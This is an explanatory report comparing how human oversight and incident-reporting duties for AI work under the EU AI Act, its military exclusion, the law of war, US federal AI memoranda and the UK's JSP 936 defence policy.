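# Human oversight and incident reporting across civilian and military AI rules

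## Two sets of rules and what it takes to move a principle between them

Human oversight and incident reporting are ways to keep people answerable for what artificial intelligence (AI) systems do. Human oversight means a person can understand, monitor, override and stop a system. Incident reporting means those who make or use a system must report harm it causes, usually to a regulator. The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 regulation, requires both for some civilian systems but does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Armed forces work under other rules, which grew out of the law of war, weapons policy and accident investigation.

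Lawyers, officials and researchers keep proposing to transfer principles between civilian and military AI governance. A transfer is the adoption in one field of a rule, concept or procedure from the other. Some proposals would require armed forces to report AI failures much as companies must. Others would bring "meaningful human control", a standard from the debates on autonomous weapons, into civilian law. Judging any of these proposals requires knowing how each body of rules works in its own field.

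### The civilian model

The AI Act adapts its procedures from the law on lifts, toys and other products. A manufacturer shows that a product meets legal requirements, puts a CE mark on it, sells it, and answers to a national inspector afterwards. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the current text, gives the definitions that apply this scheme to software. The provider is the body that develops a system or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer is the body that uses it. Either can be a company or a public authority. A conformity assessment is the process of showing that a system meets the requirements, and a market surveillance authority is the national body that polices systems once they are on sale.

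How much the law requires depends mainly on a system's purpose and much less on its underlying technique. The European Commission distinguishes four classes of risk in its overview of the Act.

| Risk class | Examples | Legal consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Social scoring; untargeted scraping of facial images | Ban |
| High | CV-sorting software; credit scoring; AI in robot-assisted surgery | Strict duties before and after sale |
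| Transparency | Chatbots; deep fakes | Duty to tell people that AI is involved |
| Minimal or none | Spam filters; AI in video games | No new rules |

Nearly all proposed transfers concern the high-risk class. A provider of a high-risk system must assess and reduce the system's risks, use good data, build in logging, write technical documentation, give the deployer clear information, provide for human oversight, and make the system accurate and secure. General-purpose models, the large models on which many other systems run, come under separate rules that the Commission's AI Office enforces.

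The high-risk duties do not yet apply. Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the amending regulation that postponed them, which has been in force since 27 July 2026. The duties will apply to listed uses such as hiring from 2 December 2027, and to AI inside regulated products from 2 August 2028. So there is no enforcement record yet for the part of the Act that advocates of transfer most want to copy.

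Fines back these duties, and Future of Life Institute's *Chapter XII* lists them as amended. A company that engages in a banned practice can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum is €15 million or 3% for a provider or deployer that breaches its duties, and €7.5 million or 1% for giving authorities false or misleading information. For small firms, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts. Each member state decides how far it will fine its own public bodies, which matters a good deal if the deployer is a ministry.

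### The military model

International humanitarian law, also called the law of war, governs conduct in armed conflict. It does not forbid soldiers to kill enemy soldiers, but it limits whom they may attack, by what means, and how much harm they may cause to everyone else. Three of its rules come up in almost every discussion of military AI.

- **Distinction.** Attackers must tell fighters and military objectives apart from civilians and civilian objects, and direct attacks only at the former. The ICRC's *Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI* (2025), on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross, gives the example of a system that looks for temporary command centres and, for want of training data on local customs, takes a peaceful gathering for enemy activity.
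- **Proportionality.** Attackers must hold back, even from a lawful target, if the civilian harm they expect would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. Levelling a full apartment block to kill one sentry on its roof would break this rule.
- **Precautions.** Attackers must do what is feasible to verify the target and spare civilians, for instance by holding fire on a bridge until a bus has crossed it.

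Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions also requires states that have joined the Protocol to determine, before any battle, whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. *AI in Defence in Europe* (2026), an overview by the law firm CMS, argues that AI systems that affect targeting should go through a structured legal review before deployment and again when their functions change materially. However, each state reviews its own weapons and need not publish its findings.

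Day-to-day control runs through the chain of command, in which each commander answers to the one above. Commanders can be prosecuted for ordering war crimes, and for failing to prevent or punish crimes by subordinates that they knew or should have known about. Military lawyers advise on targets and weapons. Much of the evidence is classified, so access is mostly limited to investigators within the forces, military courts, and in some countries legislators with special access. Journalists and the families of the dead often have to rely on what a government chooses to release.

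### Weapons, advice and the back office

"Military AI" covers software with very little in common. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) argues for judging particular systems rather than AI as a whole, and it treats decision support separately from weapons. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. A decision-support system recommends targets or actions to a person who formally decides. According to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), an autonomous weapon that misidentifies something causes harm directly, whereas a decision-support system causes harm indirectly, through the person who acts on its output. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), compares the two across the phases of the targeting cycle,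 the steps a force takes from finding a target to striking it. According to SIPRI, both shape the role left for people in decisions about force.

Back-office uses get less attention. CMS mentions logistics, training and simulation, and software that predicts equipment failures.

The case for transfer is easiest to make for predictive maintenance. A program that predicts engine failure in a military transport plane does the same job as an airline's, and its errors endanger people in the same way. There may be reasons to keep the data secret, but it is hard to see why the standard of care should differ.

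Decision-support systems are a harder case. Their form is much like that of the systems the AI Act already classifies as high-risk, since software scores or ranks people and a human signs off. But the human may be approving an air strike and may have little time to check.

The Act's idea of oversight fits autonomous weapons least well, because it depends on someone being able to step in while the system runs. *Stop Saying “AI”* discusses "last mile targeting", in which AI may take over the final stretch of an attack when a system has lost its connection to the operator. Nobody can stop the system at that point, so any human judgment has to come earlier, in the choice of where, when and against what to launch.

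### Four questions, tried on a hiring tool

A principle can lose most of its force when it moves from one set of rules to another, even if its name stays the same. "Human oversight" in a ministry's policy paper, with no outside inspector and no penalty, is a different duty from "human oversight" in a statute. The two can differ in who is bound, what triggers the duty, who checks compliance, and what follows a breach.

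The European Commission's *Employment*, a page of worked examples, describes a hiring tool that reads CVs, compares them with a job description or past hiring data, and returns scores and rankings such as "top 5 candidates". Recruiters may review and override the list, but the Commission still classes the tool as high-risk because the ranking is a primary input to the decision. In *Employment Spotlight*, a note on the Commission's draft guidelines, the law firm McCann FitzGerald tells employers that adding a "human in the loop" does not by itself take a tool out of the high-risk class.

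These rules bind the software company, as provider, and the employer, as deployer. The recruiter who oversees the software faces no fine under them. The European Commission's *Article 26*, which reproduces the deployer's duties, requires the employer to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

The tool's intended purpose determines whether the duties apply at the outset. Software that ranks applicants is covered before it has harmed anyone, while the Commission exempts software that only schedules the interviews. Later events trigger further duties. An employer with reason to think that the tool presents a risk, even when used as instructed, must suspend it and inform the provider or distributor and the authority. An employer that identifies a serious incident must report it immediately, first to the provider. Serious incidents include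 breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, so a tool that systematically marks down women could plausibly qualify even if nobody is physically injured.

The provider of hiring software makes the first check by carrying out the conformity assessment itself. This is a weaker check than many people assume, but the provider must also demonstrate conformity to a national authority that makes a reasoned request, according to Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, a copy of the current articles. The employer must keep the tool's logs for at least six months and tell workers and candidates that it uses the tool. Candidates can then do some checking themselves. They can complain to the market surveillance authority, and a rejected applicant has a right to an explanation from the employer of what part a high-risk system played in the decision. Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*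 reproduces both provisions.

A breach by either company can bring the €15 million or 3% fine, and the tool can be withdrawn from the market.

For software that recommends targets, humanitarian law binds the state and the people who plan, order and carry out attacks, and places few direct duties on the company that wrote the software. The duties arise when a state acquires a new weapon and again with every attack. It is debatable whether software that only gives advice counts as a weapon for the purposes of review. The state's own lawyers, commanders and investigators check compliance. The state may owe reparation for a breach, and individuals may face discipline or prison, a harsher penalty than any in the AI Act. But war crimes generally require intent or knowledge, so there may be nobody to punish for an honest mistake that began with bad software, whereas a negligent provider of hiring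 software can still be fined. A person whom the software has wrongly listed as a target has no right to an explanation.

### For and against transfer

The main argument for transfer is that the technology and the people are the same on both sides. Romansky (2025), in *Lessons from the EU on Confidence-Building Measures Around Artificial Intelligence*, writes that dual-use AI, which has both civilian and military uses, is among the biggest categories that armed forces buy and deploy. She gives no figure for this, but her second argument doesn't depend on one. She argues that even if a military built its AI in-house, it would use the same techniques as civilian developers. She concludes that it is possible, and even necessary, to look to civilian rules for ideas.

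The human side of the argument concerns automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. In one of the Commission's hiring examples, a background-check tool labels applicants by risk. Human review is formally part of the process, but an employer may drop the "high risk" candidates before a caseworker opens their files. In another example, caseworkers at an employment agency rely on the system's rankings because they have so many applications to review. These examples illustrate the bias but don't measure it. An intelligence officer with a long list of suggested targets and a deadline would probably feel the same pressure.

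Against this stand secrecy, the adversary, and the fact that killing in war can be lawful.

Romansky favours transfer but describes the first two obstacles to it. Armed forces are reluctant to share information about their capabilities, and some states will not accept rules that do not bind their rivals. The secrecy objection may be weaker than it seems. The AI Act already applies to police forces but exempts sensitive operational data from the deployer's duty to report, so a legislature can impose a duty on a secretive body without making it disclose such data. This does not show that the same exemption would work for an army at war.

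Besides competing, an adversary will try hacking, spoofing and supplying false data, all of which CMS lists among the risks. A safeguard can also become a weak point. For example, a remote override needs a communications link, which the adversary can jam.

The most fundamental objection to applying civilian rules to armies is that some killing in war is lawful. Product-safety law treats injury to people as a failure of the product, but injuring people is often a weapon's purpose. According to Romansky, the AI Act leaves lethal force to public international law as the framework best suited to it. The Act requires providers to report an incident or malfunction that leads to a person's death as a serious incident. An army that adopted this clause would first have to decide which deaths it covers. The clause would surely cover deaths from a strike on the wrong house, but it is much less clear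 whether it would cover civilian deaths from a strike on the right house if the commander had foreseen their number and judged it proportionate.

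## The EU AI Act's military exclusion and systems with both uses

Article 2(3) of the AI Act sets out the military exclusion, and Recital 24 explains it. Recitals are not binding, but courts use them to interpret the articles. The exclusion depends on what a system is for, not on whether the armed forces use it, so the Act can apply to some of an army's work and can exclude systems used by a private contractor.

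### What "exclusively" means

*Article 2*, an online copy of the provision as amended in 2026, sets out the exclusion in three parts. The Act does not apply to areas outside EU law, and it does not affect member states' powers over national security. It does not apply to AI systems "where and in so far" as they are marketed, put into service or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It also does not apply to systems that are not on the EU market if their output is used in the EU exclusively for those purposes, such as an American intelligence tool that sends its reports to a European army.

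The word "exclusively" in the military exclusion could mean that a system with even one police customer loses the exemption for all its users. The words "in so far" and Recital 24 (reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu) count against that reading. The drafters treated marketing and use separately, and each can be for an excluded purpose or not, which gives four combinations.

| Marketed for | Used for | Who must comply with the Act |
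|---|---|---|
| Military purposes only | Military purposes only | Nobody |
| Military purposes only | Policing or another civilian purpose, even temporarily | The body that puts it to the new use, unless the system already complies |
| Both | Both | The provider, and the civilian users; the military use stays exempt |
| Civilian purposes only | Military purposes | The provider, for its civilian product; the army's use is exempt |

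The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security rules for connected products, exempts products "developed or modified exclusively" for national security or defence, in the copy by Springlex (2024). This exemption depends on how the manufacturer made the product. Under the AI Act, by contrast, an army can buy ordinary commercial software and use it unchanged outside the Act.

According to the European Commission's non-binding *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), the exclusion depends on the purpose or use, not on who carries out the activity. The Act therefore does not cover a contractor that runs face recognition for an intelligence agency, but it does cover a police force that runs the same software to catch burglars, because preventing and investigating crime counts as law enforcement. A test based on the type of organisation would have been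 easier to apply, but it would have exempted everything a defence ministry does and covered companies that do the army's work. A ministry that used CV-ranking software to hire civilian clerks would struggle to show that the purpose was exclusively military, although Recital 24 has no example of this kind.

### Four systems

A company might sell the same image-analysis software to an army, which looks for vehicles near a front line, and to a police force, which looks for suspects in camera footage. The Commission discusses a very similar case and says that a company offering remote biometric identification (software that recognises people at a distance, usually by their faces) for both law enforcement and national security must make the product comply with the Act. If the police use is on the high-risk list, the company must meet all of a provider's duties, from risk management to the conformity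 assessment. Remote identification of people is on the list, but software that only counts cars probably isn't. The police force has a deployer's duties, which include assigning competent overseers, keeping logs and reporting incidents, while the army has no duties under the Act.

If police find that software also sold to the army presents a risk, they must suspend its use and report the risk. The Act requires no report if the army finds the same fault, so the company may never hear of it. If the company does hear, its duty to correct non-compliant products should still cover the copies it sold to the police.

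A company with civilian and military customers can sell both the same product if it complies with the AI Act. A second, non-compliant version makes sense only if the army wants something that the civilian rules forbid or make expensive. *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024), a legal analysis by Plixavra Vogiatzoglou on Verfassungsblog, therefore seems to go too far in predicting that such companies will have to build at least two systems, one compliant and one not.

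The Act does not at first cover a face-recognition product built for the battlefield, so nobody has to assess its conformity. If the maker later markets it to airports or police forces, the maker becomes an ordinary provider and must first make the product comply with the Act. If an army instead lends it to the police, the police must ensure that it complies, and under the Commission's guidelines, compliance must be verified before the new use begins. A civilian buyer can also legally become the provider, for instance by changing a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk.

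That buyer may lack the records it needs. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026) explains that the Digital Omnibus, this year's amending regulation, clarified the original provider's duty to help. The provider must hand over the technical documentation needed for the assessment, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. A breach now falls in the Act's middle band of fines. However, the duty applies to the original provider of a high-risk system, and a defence firm could argue that it never became one because its military sale was exempt.

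The bans affect police buyers sooner than the high-risk duties do. Police may use real-time face recognition in public places only for narrow purposes, such as searching for victims of certain crimes or preventing a specific terrorist attack, and a court or independent authority must normally approve it beforehand. Most of the ways a police force would want to use a product could therefore be illegal, even if an army used the same product freely.

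A market for products with both military and civilian uses already exists. Besliu (2026) reports in *Europe’s AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life* that Unit 8200, part of Israeli military intelligence, has used software from the firm Corsight alongside Google Photos to help identify potential targets. Corsight claims the software can accurately recognize people in poor images with less than half the face visible. Before a sale to European civilian buyers, a conformity assessment would have to address how often it misidentifies people under those conditions.

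Border surveillance is harder to classify, because soldiers in many countries help border guards. The classification depends on what the system is used for, even when soldiers operate it. Watching for an enemy column is defence, while detecting people who cross without papers is border management, which the Act lists as a high-risk field. The Commission places the work of Frontex, the EU's border agency, within the Act. If soldiers use AI to detect and identify migrants, the company that supplies the system has the duties of a provider and the army has those of a deployer. A camera tower used for both purposes must comply with the Act for border management, but the Act does not apply to the army's use of it for defence.

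A government could reply that irregular crossings threaten national security, especially if a hostile neighbour organises them. The Court of Justice of the European Union defines national security as protecting the essential functions of the state and the fundamental interests of society, for example from terrorism. It has refused to extend the term to road safety or the running of the courts. Verfassungsblog points out that EU law describes *public* security, which the Act still covers, in almost the same words. The Court distinguishes the two by how serious and specific the threat is. For national security, it must go beyond the general, permanent risk of tensions and crime. Routine patrols would not meet this test. An organised attempt to force a border might, but the software's legal status would then change with the crisis, and no provider can design a product for that before selling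 it.

The fourth system is a general-purpose model, such as a large language model, that a company licenses to a defence ministry. Article 2(3) mentions only "AI systems", while the neighbouring exclusions for research mention "AI systems or AI models", so on a literal reading the defence exclusion does not cover models. This makes little difference to a company that also sells the model to civilians, because it must meet the Act's duties for general-purpose models anyway. It must document the model, inform firms that build on it and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of the most capable models must also assess systemic risks and report serious incidents. The ministry's own tool for analysing intelligence, built on top of the model, is a system with an exclusively military purpose, so it falls outside the Act. The licence contract largely determines what the ministry may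 do with it.

The literal reading has a strange result if the tool causes a disaster. The provider of a very capable model might have to report to the Commission's AI Office on an incident inside a defence ministry. The ministry would answer that the Act cannot affect national powers over national security, and the first part of Article 2(3) would support it. The problem is sharper for a model made solely for the armed forces. The drafters may not have considered this, because they wrote the rules for systems first and added general-purpose models later.

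### Which duties apply now

The Digital Omnibus, formally the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), changed the Act's timetable and amended other paragraphs of Article 2 but left the military exclusion as it was.

| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The rules on scope, including Article 2(3), and the original bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
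| 2 August 2026 | The Act in general, except provisions with their own dates |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent, or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for listed uses, including biometrics, policing and border management |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products |

The model provider in the fourth example therefore has duties today, while the first three companies are subject mainly to the bans. Even under the bans, the exclusion has hardly been tested. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* found that no authority had announced any enforcement action on the bans a year after they began to apply.

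High-risk systems already on the market before the Act's duties start to apply to them are not covered unless their design later changes significantly. A system counts as on the market once the first unit of its type and model is sold. A provider could therefore sell a system to an army before December 2027, offer the unchanged design to civilian buyers afterwards, and claim the grace period. An exempt military sale probably does not count as the first sale, but the recital on the grace period does not mention military sales. The claim would be less useful for systems intended for public authorities, because providers and deployers of older high-risk systems of this kind must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

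### The treaty, the law of war and the Court

Recital 24 gives two main reasons for the exclusion. The first is that Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union leaves national security as the sole responsibility of each member state. The second is that public international law, which includes humanitarian law, is the more appropriate framework for lethal force and other military activities.

The second reason is strong for attacks, which product-safety law fits badly, but much weaker for the rest of the exclusion. Humanitarian law has few rules for software that an intelligence service runs at home in peacetime. For national security work, the drafters relied instead on national rules, which differ from country to country.

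Two judgments that the Court of Justice gave on 6 October 2020 count against the treaty argument. Both concerned laws that made telecoms companies keep customers' traffic and location data, or pass it to the authorities, for security purposes. Governments argued that Article 4(2) put such laws outside EU law. In *Privacy International*, a British case, the Court accepted that states define their own essential security interests, but it held that a national security aim does not by itself make EU law inapplicable. In *La Quadrature du Net*, on French and Belgian laws, it held that EU law applies when a state imposes duties on private companies, though not when the state acts by its own means. Governments could still use security to justify a measure, provided they proved that it was justified. The Court allowed general data retention, for example, for a limited time and subject to independent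 review, when there was a serious threat to national security that was genuine and present or foreseeable.

Article 2(3) exempts both public bodies and private companies. Verfassungsblog argues that this may conflict with the Court's case law, which ranks above the Act. That argument probably reads too much into the judgments. The Court was applying privacy rules that already covered telecoms companies. It did not hold that the EU must regulate every company that works on national security, and legislators can choose to write a narrower law.

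But the judgments weaken the drafters' first reason. If the EU could regulate telecoms companies that serve intelligence agencies despite Article 4(2), it could presumably also regulate companies that sell those agencies AI. If so, exempting the sellers was largely a political choice. This argument is stronger for surveillance than for weapons, because neither case concerned the conduct of armed forces.

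### Objections from both directions

One complaint about the exclusion is that companies and governments decide for themselves whether it applies. A provider states its product's intended purpose in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation, and Article 2(3) does not require anyone to approve a claim that the purpose is military. The Court's case law helps to some extent, because a government cannot settle the question just by invoking national security. But someone must still bring a case, and people seldom sue over software they do not know about. Verfassungsblog reports that civil society groups fear governments will use the exception for border management and other work that has little to do with national security.

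Data protection law covers some of the systems that the AI Act excludes. It still applies where an agency's data came from private companies or the police, so a data protection authority may be able to act where the AI regulator cannot. But it does not require the AI Act's conformity assessment or trained overseers, and it does not apply to software that processes no personal data, such as a program that identifies tanks.

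The EU also has no regulator for the exempt systems. The European Defence Fund pays for military AI projects such as FaRADAI (€18 million), on AI for settings with little data, and EU-GUARDIAN (€13.5 million), on handling cyber incidents in military networks. Besliu found no single EU institution with the authority to follow such systems once the projects end. A Commission spokesperson told her that the fund is only a research and development instrument. Emanuele Gambula of the legal research group Lexify answered the wider criticism by saying that procurement, certification and operational standards already bind defence suppliers in practice. That may well be true of reliability, but those standards serve the armed forces as customer, and it is less clear that they protect anyone a system misidentifies after it has moved to civilian use.

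Aljosa Ajanovic of the digital rights group EDRi told Besliu that checking a military system only when it is sold for civilian use is too late, because regulators can no longer fully examine how the developers collected data and trained the model. Civilian systems also stay outside the Act until they reach the market or real-world testing, but their developers know from the start that they will have to document their training data. A military developer does not have that reason to keep records, and may have used classified data that it cannot show to a civilian inspector. If the Act is applied strictly, some military systems could never lawfully become high-risk civilian products without retraining. It is not yet known whether national authorities will insist on this.

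Some defence analysts worry instead that the Act will burden armed forces indirectly, by slowing companies whose technology has both civilian and military uses. *The EU AI Act could hurt military innovation in Europe* (2024), a commentary from the American think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), predicted this before the Act took effect, and the Omnibus has since postponed the most expensive duties. The concern is still reasonable for small firms that cannot afford separate civilian and military versions.

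### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU and with more members, opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature in 2024. The convention treats defence and national security differently, whereas the AI Act treats them alike. It excludes "matters relating to national defence", a phrase from the organisation's 1949 statute, which keeps defence out of its remit. This exclusion has no test of exclusive purpose. States also need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security interests, on the understanding that those activities respect democratic institutions and international law, including human rights law.

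The convention binds states, while the AI Act binds providers and deployers directly, so the Act has much more detailed rules for a company that sells a system to both an army and a police force. The convention goes further than the Act in one respect, because its national security exception includes a reminder of human rights duties. Verfassungsblog finds even this exception hard to justify, because the European Convention on Human Rights does not exclude national security from its scope. States that belong to that older treaty remain bound by it whatever they exempt from their AI rules, and a person harmed by a secret system can still take the state to the European Court of Human Rights after trying the national courts.

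## Civilian risk rules rewritten for defence in the US, the UK and the EU

A government that leaves defence out of its civilian AI rules still has to tell its forces how they may use AI. In late 2024 the United States and the United Kingdom issued internal policies that borrowed from civilian practice, and EU defence ministries approved a joint white paper. The American policy followed its civilian model most closely, and it is the one a later government has cancelled.

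### The American rule and its civilian model

*Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Young, 2024) set the civilian rule in the US. Shalanda Young issued this memorandum, M-24-10, as director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies' spending and management. It gave agencies until 1 December 2024 to adopt minimum practices for AI that affected people's rights or safety, or stop using it. The memorandum did not cover AI inside a "national security system", which US law defines mainly as one that serves intelligence, military command or weapons. The definition excludes routine payroll and personnel software, so the Pentagon's ordinary office systems came under the civilian rule.

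Seven months later, Biden's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) set policy for the systems that M-24-10 had left out. The detailed rules were in a companion document, the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024). Together, M-24-10 and the framework were meant to cover all federal use of AI. The EU has no comparable second rule for the systems its civilian rules leave out.

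The US national security framework, which covered intelligence agencies, listed nine prohibited uses of AI. For example, agencies could not track people solely because they exercised constitutional rights, or work out someone's religion or politics from biometric data alone. They also could not infer people's emotions without a lawful and justified reason, such as the health of consenting staff. M-24-10, which covered civilian agencies, banned no uses by name. Those agencies could try AI for any lawful purpose, but had to stop using a system if its risks stayed too high. The EU's AI Act bans some practices similar to those on the US list, but its bans do not apply to purely military or national security uses.

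Some of these bans were weaker than they looked. Two covered only conduct that was already unlawful, such as unlawfully suppressing free speech. A third let agencies use AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike, provided that they had tested it rigorously and that trained staff oversaw it and remained responsible for the estimate. This was the closest the framework came to targeting, because commanders use such estimates to judge proportionality. The only ban with no civilian model prohibited agencies from removing the human "in the loop" from actions critical to informing and carrying out the president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

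M-24-10 had two categories for uses that were allowed but risky, "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI. The framework also had two categories. Its "high-impact" category also covered risks to national security, international norms and democratic values, and the other covered AI that affected federal personnel, such as in hiring or promotion. To decide whether a use was rights-impacting, safety-impacting or high-impact, an agency had to ask whether the AI's output was a principal basis for a decision or action, much as the European Commission does with hiring tools.

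The framework also presumed that certain uses were high-impact, including identifying people in real time for military action using only biometrics, and classifying someone as a suspected terrorist in a way that could affect their safety or liberty. It adopted M-24-10's list of presumed uses too, but only for activities that took place in the United States, affected US persons or related to immigration.

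Weapons with autonomous functions stayed under a separate Pentagon policy, Directive 3000.09. Software that recommends a building as a target is not a weapon and does not classify a person, so it would count as high-impact only under the general definition. The agency that wanted to use the software would decide whether it met that definition.

### Which safeguards crossed over

The minimum practices show most clearly what the drafters kept and what they dropped.

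| Practice | M-24-10 (civilian) | 2024 framework (national security) |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment before use | Purpose, benefits, risks, data and the people most affected | Purpose, benefits, risks and data |
| Independent evaluation | Mandatory | Mandatory "to the extent practicable" |
| Repeat review by people | At least once a year, with new tests | "At appropriate intervals" |
| Automation bias | Part of operator training | Agencies must have processes, including training, to reduce it |
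| Human oversight | Agencies identify decisions that AI may not take without extra oversight, and need a fail-safe where nobody can step in at once | "Appropriate human consideration and/or oversight", with clear accountability and a route to senior leaders |
| Notice of an adverse decision | For people whom rights-impacting AI affects | For federal staff and people with a job offer |
| Appeal to a person | Where practicable | For the same staff, where practicable |
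| Opt-out | Where practicable | None |
| Consultation | Affected communities and the public | The workforce, as appropriate |

The defence rules kept the engineering safeguards but worded them more loosely. Agencies still had to assess, test and monitor a system and train its operators. The rules dropped most of the safeguards that depend on the affected person, except where that person was a government employee.

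Under M-24-10, if a benefits agency's software marked a claim as fraudulent, the agency had to tell the claimant and, where practicable, have a person reconsider the case. If an intelligence agency's software marked a traveller as a suspected terrorist, the framework required the agency to test and monitor the software, but not to notify the traveller or offer an appeal. The obvious reason is that notice would warn a real suspect, and M-24-10 let agencies delay notice during active criminal investigations for the same reason. But an innocent traveller is often the only person who knows that the data is wrong, and the framework provided no substitute for letting the traveller challenge it.

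The missing fail-safe is harder to explain. M-24-10 required one where immediate human intervention was not practicable, which is more common in military operations than in a benefits office. The drafters may have thought that Directive 3000.09 covered this for weapons, but that would still leave out fast cyber tools and systems that feed targets to a commander.

The framework's provisions on internal reporting were stronger than those of its model, M-24-10, which treated AI incidents mainly as a subject on which agencies should share good practice. The framework required channels for operators to report unsafe or prohibited uses, and updated protections for whistleblowers. It also asked agencies to consider having oversight officials record AI incidents and lessons learned. These reports stayed inside the government, whereas a serious incident under the AI Act is reported to a regulator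 outside the company that caused it.

Both rules allowed an agency's chief AI officer to waive a minimum practice if it would increase the risks it was meant to reduce or create an unacceptable impediment to critical operations. The framework also allowed a waiver if the practice would cause "exceptionally grave damage to national security", the phrase US officials use to define top secret information. A national security waiver expired after a year unless the officer renewed it, and the president's national security adviser had to be told of it within three days. A civilian waiver had no fixed end, but the agency had to certify each year that it was still valid, and OMB had to be told of the waiver within 30 days. The rules differed most in what had to be published. Civilian agencies had to publish a summary of each waiver and its justification, as far as the law allowed, while the defence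 secretary and the director of national intelligence had to publish only the number of waivers.

### What happened to both after January 2025

OMB replaced M-24-10 with memorandum M-25-21 on 3 April 2025. The new memorandum instructs agencies to prioritise innovation, governance and public trust while removing bureaucratic barriers, according to its entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies (*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, 2025). Agencies must still appoint a chief AI officer and manage the risks of "high-impact" AI. The national security framework had already used that label, although this doesn't prove that OMB took it from there.

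The framework formally outlasted the civilian rules it was modelled on. Its minimum practices were due 180 days after publication, in April 2025, three months after Donald Trump took office. On 5 June 2026 he signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ended the framework by rescinding and replacing Biden's memorandum "and associated guidance". NSPM-11 ordered a new governance policy for national security systems within 90 days, by 3 September 2026, and required it to be as consistent with civilian rules such as M-25-21 as is appropriate. It does not require the policy to be public, and it provides for a classified annex.

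NSPM-11 has no direct replacement for the nine prohibited uses. It forbids using AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or carry out unlawful surveillance, and it keeps commanders and agency heads accountable. It has no specific rule on casualty estimates or nuclear decisions. It defines "AI incident response" but creates no duties under that term, so any reporting duties will have to come from the new policy or the annex.

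Commentators disagree about the direction of the change. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a shift from governance first to adoption first. EPIC, a privacy group, argues in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum, NSPM-11, removes guardrails and gives only lip service to constitutional rights. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees a more cautious stance in NSPM-11 and an executive order issued the same week. Klare's baseline is the free hand that Trump had earlier given technology firms, while Small Wars Journal compares NSPM-11 with Biden's policy. Biden's policy is the relevant baseline for someone asking what became of the 2024 safeguards.

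### JSP 936 and the British approval levels

Britain has no general AI statute, so the UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936, draws on civilian technical standards and public-sector guidance. This Joint Service Publication is an internal policy that binds the ministry and all the armed services. It covers software that recognises objects in surveillance images, tools that propose courses of action to commanders, and language models used in human resources. It does not cover search engines or low-risk office tools.

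The ministry tells its programmes to adopt civil standards where possible, then consult military ones for the "military delta", the difference that military conditions make. For example, if the army buys a self-driving lorry designed for motorways, it must work out how a war zone differs from the conditions the maker had in mind, test the lorry for any drop in performance, and pay particular attention to sabotage by an adversary. This is a sensible way to adapt civilian rules for military use in general, because someone has to explain what is different about war before setting a civilian rule aside.

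JSP 936 also addresses the fact that weapons are often meant to injure people. Project teams must identify everyone a system affects, including "targets of military action", and assess its impact on them. But the ministry distinguishes harmful effects from a capability's intended military effects, so the death of an enemy soldier in a planned attack is not in itself a software fault. Civilian deaths that a commander foresees but does not intend presumably count as harm, which the team must then weigh against the benefits of using AI, a step that a product-safety inspection would not include.

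The ministry's rules do not list banned or approved systems. According to the ministry, compliance depends on how a system does something rather than what it does, and most concepts can be made acceptable with the right design and human involvement. This is nearly the opposite of the AI Act, which classifies systems largely by purpose. The ministry requires each project team to assess ethical risks at the start and again after any material change, and the resulting rating determines who must approve the project.

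| Ethical risk with safeguards in place | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The second permanent under-secretary, one of the ministry's most senior officials, or ministers by exception |
| Major | A defence-wide body, such as the committee that approves investments |
| Moderate or minor | The service or organisation that runs the project, which may delegate the decision |

A weakness of this method is that it rates residual risk, the risk that remains if the safeguards are in place and work as intended. For example, a team working on a tool that marks vehicles in drone footage as possible targets might plan for an analyst to check every mark, rate the remaining risk as moderate, and keep the decision within its own service. If the analyst turns out to have only a few seconds for each vehicle, the check won't be an effective safeguard, but the project will already have avoided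 senior scrutiny because of it. Under the AI Act, by contrast, a provider usually cannot take a system out of the high-risk class by adding a human reviewer.

Other provisions reduce this danger. Teams must repeat the risk assessment as circumstances change. Uses of AI in "kinetic effects" (physical force) merit special attention, and the ministry's central AI policy unit must be told about them when the risk is high enough. For software that advises an operator, the ministry recommends, but does not require, identifying the operator's other sources of information, so that the team can tell how much the advice will influence the decision. This is a more practical test of automation bias than a general order to train people.

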